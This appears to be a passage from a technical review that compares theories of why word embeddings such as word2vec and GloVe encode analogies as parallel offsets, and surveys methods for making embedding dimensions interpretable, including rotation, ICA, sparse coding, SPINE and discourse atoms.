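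The ratio account restates a fact about vectors as a fact about text, but doesn't explain why text has that property. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, raised two further objections. Pennington and colleagues chose GloVe's formula by requiring vector differences to correspond to probability ratios, so they assumed the linear structure they wanted to explain. The fit is also poor. When Arora and colleagues trained vectors to match PMI values, the weighted average error was 17%, and scoring one candidate answer involves six dot products, each with its own error. The gap between the right answer and the runner-up is usually smaller than these errors, so one would expect the method to fail.

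### A random walk through topics

Arora and colleagues proposed an explanation based on a model of how text is generated. In this model, a "discourse vector" represents what the text is currently about and drifts slowly through the embedding space. At each step *t*, the model produces a word *w* with probability proportional to $\exp(c_t\cdot v_w)$, where $c_t$ is the discourse vector at that step and $v_w$ is the word's vector. In an example from an earlier draft of the paper, they suppose that one coordinate stands for gender. The model is then more likely to produce *king* and *man* when the discourse vector is positive on that coordinate, and *queen* and *woman* when it is negative.

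The central assumption is isotropy: the word vectors spread out evenly in all directions. The sum that turns the scores into probabilities is then close to the same number *Z* for almost every discourse vector. This allows Arora and colleagues to average over all the places the walk might be, and they obtain, for vectors of *d* dimensions,

$$\log p(w,w') \approx \frac{|v_w+v_{w'}|^2}{2d}-2\log Z, \qquad \log p(w)\approx\frac{|v_w|^2}{2d}-\log Z.$$

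Subtracting the two single-word terms from the joint term leaves $\mathrm{PMI}(w,w')\approx v_w\cdot v_{w'}/d$. This is nearly Levy and Goldberg's result, but it holds in few dimensions because the model starts from low-dimensional vectors and derives the counts from them.

The same assumption explains why the errors have so little effect. The offset between two words has to satisfy one noisy equation for each word in the vocabulary. With 68,430 words and, say, 300 dimensions, there are 68,430 equations for 300 unknowns. If the noise has no systematic relation to the word vectors, most of it cancels, as it does when fitting a straight line through many scattered points. Arora and colleagues proved that this multiplies the relative error by about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* is the size of the vocabulary, so the error here would be about 15 times smaller. On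 this account, compression helps analogies because it averages out noise.

But the proof assumes that the ratios are equal, up to noise, for any relation it applies to. The model explains why parallel offsets persist even when the fit is poor, but not why *king* and *queen* should differ in the same way as *man* and *woman*.

Some of the model's predictions held up on Wikipedia. For most of 1,000 random discourse vectors, the normalising sum was within 10% of its average, and the squared length of a word's vector rose with the logarithm of its frequency (a correlation of 0.75). Most of these checks used vectors that Arora and colleagues had trained on an objective derived from the model. Word2vec's own vectors seem to fit the model less well. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that they cluster in a narrow cone, with the context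 vectors pointing the opposite way. How tightly they cluster depends on the ratio of real to noise pairs in training.

### Paraphrases

A different line of work starts from addition: in many embeddings, adding the vectors for *man* and *royal* gives a vector close to *king*. *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity* (Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney, 2017) explains this by treating *king* as a paraphrase of the other two words together. The "Uniform" in the title refers to the proof's requirement that all words be equally frequent. Real word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are extremely common and most are rare.

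Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, removed that requirement and extended the idea to analogies. In their definition, one set of words paraphrases another if the same context words appear around both, with the same probabilities. The king and queen analogy then amounts to the claim that the text around *king* and *woman* together resembles the text around *man* and *queen* together. Writing $\mathrm{PMI}_x$ for the list of a word's PMI values with every context word, they showed that

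$$\mathrm{PMI}_{queen} = \mathrm{PMI}_{king}-\mathrm{PMI}_{man}+\mathrm{PMI}_{woman}+\rho+\delta.$$

The paraphrase error ρ has one entry for each context word *c*, equal to $\log\frac{p(c\,\mid\,queen,\,man)}{p(c\,\mid\,king,\,woman)}$. The dependence error δ measures how far the two words in each set are from occurring independently. The constant log *k* cancels because each side of the analogy has two words.

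With both errors included, the equation holds for any four words, even unrelated ones, so it explains analogies only if the errors are small. Allen and Hospedales define an analogy in a way that makes ρ small, and they argue that the parts of δ tend to cancel. They also assume that every small set of words occurs together somewhere in the text, and that compressing PMI lists into word vectors roughly preserves addition.

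Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured the errors on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. They found the assumption about compression plausible, since the numbers in a word's vector had an average correlation of 0.64 with those that a linear compression of its PMI list would give. But only 16% of the word sets in the Bigger Analogy Test Set, such as *king* with *woman*, ever appeared together within a window of five words. The error terms are undefined for the rest. Word2vec vectors that Fournier and Dunbar trained on the same text with the same window still reached normal scores on that test.

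For the sets that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked 100 million possible pairs of frequent words by how well they paraphrased each set. If paraphrase explained the analogies, the pair from the analogy should have ranked near the top, but its average rank was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the category. The dependence errors did not cancel either, and were three to nine times as large as the paraphrase errors.

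The sample is so small that estimates of how often three words occur together are very noisy. Allen and Hospedales had explicitly assumed a corpus and window large enough to avoid this problem, so the measurements do not contradict their theorem. But they do show that word2vec can learn analogies from text with hardly any usable evidence of paraphrase, which makes paraphrase an unlikely cause.

### A condition on the pairs themselves

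Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked for a condition that anyone could check from the counts of the four words. They started from geometry: the corners of a parallelogram lie in one plane, and its opposite sides are equally long. Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors is a constant minus a multiple of

$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y),$$

which they call the co-occurrence shifted PMI. Every pair in a relation should therefore have the same csPMI, and *king* and *man* should have the same csPMI as *queen* and *woman*. Strictly, these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a flat figure shaped like a bow tie also has opposite sides of equal length.

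The evidence is suggestive. Across the 14 categories of the Google analogy set, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more from pair to pair (a correlation of −0.70). Common capitals had the lowest variance and an accuracy of 95%, while currencies had the highest variance and an accuracy of 9%. Frequency could explain part of this pattern. The median country-capital pair in the common capitals category co-occurred about 3,400 times in Wikipedia, and the median country-currency pair only 19 times, so both the counts and the vectors are less reliable for currencies.

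The assumptions are harder to accept. Ethayarajh and colleagues require the factorisation to be exact, every word to have the same probability of appearing near itself, and every context vector to be the same multiple of its word vector. The last condition would rule out negative eigenvalues in the factorised table, but Allen and Hospedales note that real PMI tables have them. The condition also conflicts with Mimno and Thompson's finding that the two kinds of vector point in opposite directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conditions idealised and argue that they can be informative without holding exactly.

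### Which approximation does word2vec learn?

*Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) argues that a contrastive training objective, which pulls real pairs of words together and pushes random pairs apart, is enough to make the lines between analogous words parallel. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025), Karkada, Simon and colleagues calculated the vectors that training produces in a slightly simplified version of word2vec.

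They replaced the loss with a simpler curve that matches it closely when dot products are small, as they are early in training. They also used one set of vectors for both roles, so that *x* is now the dot product of two word vectors. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words *i* and *j* co-occur, and $P_iP_j$ the probability that they would do so by chance. Leaving aside weights, the approximate loss for the pair is

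$$P_{ij}\left(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\right)+P_iP_j\left(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\right).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives a new target for the dot product, which Karkada and colleagues call M*:

$$M^*_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

M* is the difference between the actual and the chance probability, divided by their average. It is close to PMI for pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, but it can never leave the range from −2 to 2. The earlier table of counts shows the effect:

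| Pair | Actual count ÷ chance count | PMI (natural log) | M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *information*, *data* | 1.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| *cherry*, *pie* | 20.8 | 3.04 | 1.82 |
| *cherry*, *computer* | 0.0096 | −4.64 | −1.96 |
| *strawberry*, *computer* | 0 | −∞ | −2 |

Karkada and colleagues then chose weights that reduce the influence of frequent pairs, much as word2vec does when it discards many occurrences of common words. With these weights, training amounts to finding the short vectors whose dot products come closest to M* in squared error, a problem with a known solution. The solution uses the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that each assign one number to every word. A pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for, and a model with 200 dimensions learns the 200 patterns with the largest eigenvalues. As in word2vec, the solution fixes the vectors only up to a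 rotation.

The theory also predicts the order in which patterns are learned. If training starts from very small random vectors, each pattern stays near zero for a while, grows quickly and then levels off. A pattern with eigenvalue λ and starting strength $s^2$ takes about $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2}$ to appear, so patterns with larger eigenvalues appear first. The loss falls in steps, and with each step the vectors spread into one more dimension. On Wikipedia, the words closest to the first pattern were personal names such as *jones*, *david* and *michael*. *Government* and *council* were closest to the second, and *adjacent*, *located* and *north* to the third. For the hundredth pattern, the closest words included *doctor*, *bar*, *oregon* and *ultimate*, which have no obvious theme.

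To see whether the simplified model resembles the real one, Karkada and colleagues trained both on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and 200 dimensions. They also compressed several tables directly:

| Vectors | Google analogies | Word similarity (MEN test) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| M*, compressed directly | 66.3% | 0.755 |
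| PMI with negatives set to zero, compressed | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| PMI, compressed | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The first few patterns in word2vec and the simplified model also matched, apart from their order. The last row of the table shows that the best low-dimensional approximation to PMI in squared error is almost useless for analogies, even though PMI is the ideal target when there are enough dimensions. The approximation uses up its few dimensions fitting word pairs that rarely or never co-occur, because their PMI values are so extreme. M* keeps those values small. Older theories that treat word2vec as a good overall fit to the PMI values therefore describe a different set of vectors.

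Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that some steps in their derivation for random starting vectors still need to be made rigorous, and that in word2vec itself the patterns mix slightly as they grow. They also did not test GloVe.

To study analogies, they collected the offsets for each relation, such as *went* minus *going* and the same difference for other verbs. The offsets behaved like one shared direction plus random noise, and a few of the strongest patterns made up most of the shared direction. The first dimensions they added strengthened the shared direction, and later ones added mostly noise. This is an observation about M*, though, and their theory doesn't explain why the offsets share a direction.

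### Words as lists of attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada, Bahri and colleagues (2025) address that question using an idea from psychology, that a word is a list of attributes, such as royal or not royal, male or female. In their simplest model, every attribute has two values and affects co-occurrence independently of the others. The probability that two words occur together, divided by the probability expected by chance, is then a product with one factor for each attribute. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which produces the parallelogram.

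Four words are enough to show it. Suppose that sharing the royalty attribute multiplies two words' chance of co-occurring by 1.6 and differing in it multiplies the chance by 0.4. For gender, let the factors be 1.2 and 0.8. These numbers are invented. *Man* and *woman* agree on royalty and differ in gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. *Man* and *queen* differ in both, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Taking natural logarithms of all the ratios gives the PMI table:

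| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.652 | 0.247 | −0.734 | −1.139 |
| woman | 0.247 | 0.652 | −1.139 | −0.734 |
| king | −0.734 | −1.139 | 0.652 | 0.247 |
| queen | −1.139 | −0.734 | 0.247 | 0.652 |

Subtracting the *man* row from the *king* row and adding the *woman* row gives (−1.139, −0.734, 0.247, 0.652), which is exactly the *queen* row. The first entry, for example, is −0.734 − 0.652 + 0.247 = −1.139. The same calculation on the unlogged ratios gives (−0.16, 0.96, 1.76, 1.44), while the unlogged *queen* row is (0.32, 0.48, 1.28, 1.92). With these numbers, the row closest to the result is *king*.

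The table can also be compressed without loss by giving each word two coordinates, ±0.83 for royalty and ±0.45 for gender, so that *king* is (0.83, −0.45) and *queen* is (0.83, 0.45). The dot product of any two words, minus 0.24, equals their PMI up to rounding, and the four points form a rectangle. A model limited to one coordinate would keep royalty, the stronger attribute, and could not tell *king* from *queen*. Korchinski and colleagues use this to explain why analogies improve as dimensions are added and then level off. In their model, *d* attributes can define $2^d$ different words, but *d* + 1 dimensions are always enough to reproduce the PMI table.

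Pennington and colleagues had to assume equal probability ratios, but these follow if attributes are independent. If two words differ only in gender, every factor except the one for gender cancels from their ratio, so the ratio is the same for all such pairs. Independence is itself a strong assumption, but it is more general because it doesn't refer to any particular analogy.

Korchinski and colleagues have two objections to the random-walk model. If word vectors spread out evenly in all directions, the main eigenvalues of the PMI table would all be the same size, but on Wikipedia they vary widely. The strongest patterns in the table also have recognisable meanings that correlate with the analogies, which would be a coincidence in a space with no preferred directions. The first objection rules out a perfectly even spread, but Arora and colleagues also gave a weaker version of their assumption,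 which only requires that no direction be far weaker than the average. In their own vectors, the average eigenvalue was about ten times the smallest. They considered this close enough, and their proof about noise still holds under the weaker assumption.

The attribute model predicts that gender analogies will still work after the most direct evidence for them is removed. Suppose someone deletes from the counts every co-occurrence of *king* with *queen*, *man* with *woman*, *actor* with *actress*, and so on. In a model with eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 cells in the table, and the deletion affects only 256 of those cells. The gender of *king* still shows in how often it occurs near every other male or female word. Korchinski and colleagues proved that in a large enough vocabulary the deletion leaves the main patterns almost unchanged.

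Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported in 2020 that analogies survive such a deletion in real text. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test with Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and the Google analogy set. They blanked out the co-occurrence counts for the word pairs of one relation at a time, then for all the relations together, and accuracy fell only slightly. This counts against the csPMI account, which ties each analogy to how often the two words of a pair occur together, because deleting those co-occurrences should destroy the condition it relies on.

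The Wikipedia tests also matched the model in another way: vectors built from the logarithm of the ratios solved more analogies than vectors built from the ratios themselves, and kept their accuracy as dimensions increased. This is compatible with the 8.4% that Karkada and colleagues got from PMI, because Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm. A pair that never co-occurs therefore gets −4.6 instead of minus infinity. Like M*, this stops the empty cells from dominating the fit.

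Korchinski and colleagues tested the model with 12 attributes. They kept only 15% of the possible words, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added random noise to what was left. Most analogies still worked. They acknowledge that real vocabularies depart from the model in less random ways. Words such as *bank* have several unrelated senses, and some attributes only make sense for words that already have another attribute.

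### What each account assumes and derives

| Account | Assumes | Derives |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratios (Pennington and colleagues) | Pairs in the same relation have nearly equal ratios | Parallel offsets, if the factorisation is exact |
| Random walk (Arora and colleagues) | Slowly drifting topics, evenly spread vectors, and equal ratios up to noise | Dot products close to PMI in few dimensions, longer vectors for frequent words, and less noise after compression |
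| Paraphrase (Allen and Hospedales) | Analogous word sets have the same contexts, and dependence errors cancel | Parallelograms among PMI lists |
| csPMI (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | Exact factorisation, and context vectors proportional to word vectors | Equal csPMI for all pairs in a relation |
| M* (Karkada and colleagues) | An approximate loss, special weights and a very small start | The final vectors and the order of learning, from counts alone |
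| Attributes (Korchinski and colleagues) | Attributes affect co-occurrence independently | Equal ratios, exact parallelograms in few dimensions, and analogies that survive deletion of the pairs |

The attribute model derives the most about analogies, but it predicts too much regularity if every relation counts as a single attribute. *France* and *Paris* would then differ only in being a country or a capital, and their offset should match the offset between *Japan* and *Tokyo* as closely as the offsets between verb forms match each other. But in the shuffling test by Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, the correct pairing mattered far less for encyclopaedic relations, such as country and capital, than for inflections. This is plausibly because tense and number affect a word's neighbours in much the same way whatever the word, while being a capital does not. *Paris*, for example, appears in text about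 fashion and art for reasons that have little to do with being a capital.

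## Can the separate dimensions of a word vector be given meanings?

The attribute model gives royalty and gender an axis each. Word2vec's training doesn't assign attributes to axes this way, because its loss is the same after any rotation of the vectors. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) lists the words with extreme values on the dimensions where word2vec's vector for *remote* is itself most extreme. One list begins with *microsoft*, *sr*, *malaysia*, *jan* and *cruisers*.

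Researchers have tried two ways of getting more readable lists. One rotates the space until its axes line up with meanings. The other rewrites each vector with many more dimensions, often 1,000 to 3,000, of which only a few are nonzero for any one word.

### Spotting the word that does not belong

The usual measure of success is the word intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for topic models, programs that sort the words in a set of documents into themes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the classical version, in which a person sees six words, five of them the top-ranked words on a single dimension, and has to find the one that does not belong. If people can find the intruder, the top words presumably have something in common.

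Tests on word vectors often use five words, in which case a person guessing at random is right 20% of the time. In one question from *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015), the words were *naval*, *industrial*, *technological*, *marine* and *identity*, and the intruder was *identity*. Each intruder in that study came from the bottom half of the dimension's ranking but had to be in the top 10% on some other dimension.

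Human judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers instead compute a distance ratio, which is the average distance from the intruder to the top words divided by the average distance among the top words. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from one another. The ratio measures closeness between vectors, which is only a proxy for what a person would recognise.

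### Rotating the axes

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, borrowed factor rotation from psychology. Psychologists use factor analysis to find a few hidden factors behind many questionnaire answers, but the raw factors are as hard to name as the axes of a word vector. In one survey, the statement "Engineering fascinates me" scored 0.67 on the first factor and 0.63 on the second. After a rotation, it scored 0.16 and 0.91. A question about defining problems went from 0.76 and −0.39 to 0.83 and 0.15. Each item now belonged mainly to one factor, and the factors could easily be named as problem solving and interest in engineering.

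To find such a rotation for words, Park and colleagues minimised

$$f(\Lambda) = (1-\kappa)\sum_i\sum_j\sum_{l\neq j}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2 \;+\; \kappa\sum_j\sum_i\sum_{l\neq i}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2,$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ is word *i*'s value on dimension *j* after the rotation. The first term is small when each word has only a few large values, and the second when each dimension has only a few. The number κ sets the balance between them.

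The invented vectors from the start of the report, (3, 4) for *cat* and (4, 3) for *dog*, show what the first term does. Each vector contributes 2 × 9 × 16 = 288 to the sum. After the 45-degree rotation, the vectors are roughly (−0.71, 4.95) and (0.71, 4.95), and each contributes only 24.5. Both words now have one large value, on the same axis, and a person could reasonably call that axis "animal".

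Park and colleagues rotated 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors. In a random sample of the original skip-gram dimensions, one had the top words *density*, *census*, *fourier*, *editor* and *photos*. In a sample of the rotated dimensions, one had *twitter*, *facebook*, *youtube*, *myspace* and *internet*, and another was about painting. The best rotation raised the distance ratio from 1.26 to 1.60 for skip-gram and from 1.10 to 1.29 for GloVe. Giving the second term of the rotation objective too much weight made the dimensions less readable.

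Usually only one end of a rotated axis had a clear theme. Some axes instead had *depends*, *rely* and *focused* at one end and *on*, *upon* and *onto* at the other. Words in the second group follow words in the first, as in *depends on*, so these axes reflect grammatical patterns more than a scale between opposites.

Strict rotations leave every cosine unchanged, so scores on similarity and analogy tests stayed the same. Park and colleagues also tried oblique rotations, which don't require the axes to stay at right angles. These change the cosines. For skip-gram, they improved the match with human similarity ratings but lowered accuracy on grammatical analogies.

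Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the axes by the shape of the cloud of words. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) first rescaled the space so that the words spread equally far in every direction. Principal component analysis ranks directions by spread, so it can't rank them after this step. The cloud can still have spikes, though, and ICA can use them to choose the axes.

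ICA finds the spikes using the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Values along an axis that mixes many unrelated properties should therefore form a bell curve, while values along an axis for a single property should not. ICA rotates the space to make the distributions along its axes as unlike bell curves as possible. When ICA was applied to skip-gram vectors, *ferrari* scored high on an axis whose top word was *cars* and another whose top word was *italian*. *Kurosawa*, the film director, scored high on the axes for *film* and *japanese*.

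Yamagiwa and colleagues then ran ICA separately on vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. The vectors came from fastText, which is similar to word2vec but also uses pieces of words. To compare the languages, they paired the axes on which translated words had the most similar scores. All seven languages had axes for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. They also found matching axes in BERT, an early transformer language model, and in several image-recognition models.

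They call this structure universal, but their translation test suggests a looser match. When they translated English words into five other European languages by lining up the ICA axes of separately trained vectors, the top answer was right 19% of the time. That is far better than chance with 50,000 words to choose from, and better than the 1% from principal component analysis. But a method that fits one space to the other using known translations reached 85%.

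### More dimensions, mostly zero

A rotation of a 300-dimensional space produces at most 300 axes, which is not many for a whole vocabulary. Sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, removes this limit. It learns a dictionary of perhaps 3,000 directions in the same space and writes each word vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The weights form the word's new vector, which has 3,000 entries, most of them zero.

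Faruqui and colleagues found the dictionary *D* and the weights $a_i$ for each word vector $x_i$ by minimising

$$\sum_{i}\Big(\lVert x_i - D a_i\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\Big) + \tau\lVert D\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the weighted sum. The second is a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The last term keeps the directions short. Without it, the program could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the weights smaller.

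A small example shows why the penalty leads to few active directions. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and the vector to rebuild is (1, 1). Using the first two directions takes two weights of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The diagonal alone rebuilds the vector with a weight of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell had used a similar objective in 2012, but they applied it to co-occurrence statistics instead of trained vectors and allowed no negative weights. Andrews (2015), in *Compressing Word Embeddings*, recounts their argument from psychology that it would be wasteful for people to store negative facts, such as that dogs do not have wheels. When people list the properties of a concrete thing, their combined answers typically come to only 10 to 20, yet describing a whole vocabulary takes a great variety of properties.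 A plausible mental dictionary would thus include many properties, with only a few positive entries for each word.

Faruqui and colleagues showed that the same idea works on pre-trained vectors. They turned 300-dimensional GloVe and skip-gram vectors into 3,000-dimensional ones in which more than 90% of the values were zero. The new vectors did better than the originals on most tests, by 4.2 points on average across four kinds of vector. With GloVe, accuracy at classifying questions rose from 76.2% to 81.5%. Some of the gain may be due to length alone, since scores rose steadily until the new vectors were ten times as long as the old.

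### SPINE

Sparse coding has to solve an optimisation problem to find the weights for each word. Subramanian and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that researchers later applied to language models. Its first layer turns a word vector *x* into 1,000 activations *z*, and its second layer tries to rebuild *x* from them:

$$z = f(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \tilde{x} = zW_o + b_o.$$

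The matrices *W* and the constants *b* are learned. The function *f* replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. For a vocabulary *V*, the loss has three parts:

$$L = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x}\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{h}\max(0,\,\rho_h-\rho^*)^2}_{\text{average sparsity}} + \lambda_2\underbrace{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x}\sum_{h} z_h(1-z_h)}_{\text{partial sparsity}}$$

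Here $z_h$ is the activation of unit *h* for one word, and $\rho_h$ is that unit's average activation over all words. The second part penalises a unit whose average is above the target ρ*, which Subramanian and colleagues set to 0.15. They gave both penalties a weight of 1.

A unit can meet the target average without being sparse. It could have an activation of 0.15 for every word, which would make it useless as a label. The third part penalises such a unit by 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, per word. A unit that is fully on for 15% of the words and off for the rest has the same average but incurs no penalty. Adding this part made the new word2vec vectors 67% more sparse at a similar reconstruction error.

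Subramanian and colleagues trained the network on 15,000 common words, adding random noise to the vectors to make what it learned more robust. After training, one of the most active dimensions for *remote* had top words such as *villages* and *hamlet*, another had *mountainous* and *hilly*, and a third had *button* and *click*, which clearly relate to remote controls.

### Atoms of discourse

*Remote* has one vector, but its uses came apart into separate dimensions. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had an explanation for this, which builds on their random-walk model. They argued that the vector for a word with several senses is close to a weighted sum of the vectors that the senses would have if each were a separate word:

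$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx p_{\text{garment}}\,v_{\text{tie (garment)}} + p_{\text{draw}}\,v_{\text{tie (drawn match)}} + \cdots$$

Each weight *p* is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. In their model, a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average vector of the words around it in text. If 70% of the uses of *tie* concern clothing, then 70% of that average comes from sentences about clothing, so the clothing sense has a weight of 0.7 in the vector for *tie*.

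Arora and colleagues tested this by inventing ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one new word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for it. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine between the trained GloVe vector and the predicted vector was 0.91. It was still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

The equation alone cannot recover the senses of *tie*, because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others. Arora and colleagues therefore required different words to share the same parts. A direction for clothing should help to rebuild *shoe* and *jacket* as well as *tie*. They looked for a set of directions $A_1, \dots, A_m$ of length 1 that minimises

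$$\sum_w \Big\lVert v_w - \sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{w,j}A_j\Big\rVert_2^2,$$

with at most *k* nonzero weights for each word. This is sparse coding with a hard limit instead of a penalty. They called the directions "atoms of discourse", because each corresponds to something a text might be about.

They settled on about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. The squares of a word's weights add up to roughly the squared length of its vector, so allowing more atoms forces some weights to be tiny, and tiny weights are hard to tell from noise. These are the words closest to the five atoms for *tie* and for *spring*:

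| *tie* | *spring* |
|---|---|
| *trousers*, *blouse*, *waistcoat* | *beginning*, *until*, *months* |
| *season*, *teams*, *winning* | *dampers*, *brakes*, *suspension* |
| *scoreline*, *goalless*, *equaliser* | *flower*, *flowers*, *flowering* |
| *wires*, *cables*, *wiring* | *creek*, *brook*, *river* |
| *operatic*, *soprano*, *mezzo* | *humid*, *winters*, *summers* |

The method used no list of senses, yet it separated *tie* the garment from *tie* the drawn match, and *spring* the metal coil from *spring* the stream. But the atoms do not match dictionary senses one to one. *Tie* has two atoms about sport, and the season sense of *spring* seems to be spread over three. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two for a word are often mistakes, as with the opera singers here. They discarded about 100 atoms that had no discernible meaning.

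A "police lineup" test compared the atoms with human knowledge. College students collected eight related words for each of 704 senses of 200 ambiguous words. For the animal sense of *bat*, the eight included *nocturnal*, *wing* and *cave*. The program or person was given an ambiguous word and 20 such lists, and had to pick the lists that belonged to the word. When the program picked four lists per word, 65% of its picks were right, and it found 75% of the true senses. It did about as well as graduate students who had used English as a foreign language for 7 to 10 years. However, the program also used the word's ordinary vector to score the lists, because 2,000 atoms are too coarse to distinguish all the senses in a dictionary.

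### Naming the dimensions

An atom or a dictionary direction has no name until someone gives it one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, learned 1,000 directions, which they called word factors, and named them by hand. For each factor, they read the words with the largest weights, often a hundred or more, and looked for a common theme. They found that *apple* combines factors they had named "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism".

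Some factors reflected quirks of the training data or the training method. In GloVe vectors trained on web pages, *king* had a "bedding" factor that was missing from vectors trained on Wikipedia, presumably because web pages mention king-size beds more often. In fastText, *sing* scored strangely high on a factor for the *-ing* form of verbs, because fastText also learns from the letters *ing*.

Zhang and colleagues could also use the factors to edit word vectors. Adding four times the "female" factor to *king* gave a vector whose nearest word was *queen*, and adding the "superlative" factor to *good* led to *best*. But they could not find a meaning for just under 10% of the factors, some of which seemed to collect rare words regardless of meaning. Other factors were near-duplicates, so the researchers grouped those that tended to be active together.

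Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, avoided naming altogether by using real words as the dictionary. Templeton, who later worked on sparse autoencoders for language models at Anthropic, picked 3,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives. Eleven further directions stood for grammatical properties such as past tense, so that the chosen words would not have to carry grammar as well. The program then wrote every other word as a sum of these. Leaving out the grammatical terms and the smaller weights, one equation reads

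$$carbon = 0.79\,nitrogen + 0.30\,fossil + 0.13\,wood + 0.11\,global + 0.10\,atoms + \cdots$$

The restriction to real words made the reconstruction only slightly worse than a freely learned dictionary did.

### Can people see the themes?

Three of these studies ran the intrusion test on people, and all three included the sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues:

| Study and vectors | Original | Faruqui's sparse coding | Newer method |
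|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, four kinds | 57% | 71% | |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% (SPINE) |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% (SPINE) |
| Templeton, fastText | 31% | 77% | 80%, or 84% with the dimension's name shown |

In every row, people found the intruder more often with sparse vectors than with the originals. With the original GloVe vectors, they did barely better than guessing. The size of the gap is much less certain, since the same sparse coding method scored from 28% to 77%. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 dimensions that varied most in each set, which may be why people did well even with their original vectors. Subramanian and colleagues drew dimensions at random, but they ran the older method with 1,000 dimensions instead of the 3,000 its inventors had used. They had also tuned SPINE, but not the older method,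 to maximise a computed measure of how coherent the top words are, which is close to what the intrusion test measures.

Neither Park and colleagues nor Yamagiwa and colleagues asked people to judge their rotated axes. Both used the distance ratio, which does not always match human judgments. Park and colleagues calculated a lower ratio for Faruqui's sparse skip-gram vectors (1.09) than for the original vectors (1.26), although people find the sparse ones easier to read. *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation* (Xia and Zhu, 2023) reports the opposite order, using a different distance and different training data. The claim that rotation produces more readable dimensions than sparse coding therefore has little support so far.

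### What the readable versions lose

The new vectors are worst at analogies. Templeton's original fastText vectors scored 88% on the Google analogy questions, while the sparse ones, with 20 active entries on average, scored only 20%. When Templeton added the parts back together to rebuild ordinary vectors, accuracy rose only to 33%, so most of the information had been lost. With a weaker penalty and 127 active entries, the sparse vectors scored 50% and the rebuilt ones 83%, so most of the information remained and the main problem was doing arithmetic on the weights themselves.

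Andrews saw the same pattern in 2015 with an earlier sparse autoencoder. GloVe's accuracy on the Google analogy questions fell from 67% with the original vectors to 53% with the sparse ones, but vectors rebuilt from the sparse ones scored 62%. He attributes the drop to the method allowing only positive weights, while solving an analogy requires subtraction, which can produce negative ones.

Performance falls less in other uses. Templeton's vectors classified film reviews slightly better than the originals did, though SPINE lowered word2vec's correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.68 to 0.63. Subramanian and colleagues found that using 2,000 or more dimensions made SPINE's vectors easier to interpret but much worse at practical tasks. In the extreme case, where every word had its own dimension, each dimension would have a perfectly clear meaning, but the vectors would no longer show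 which words are alike.

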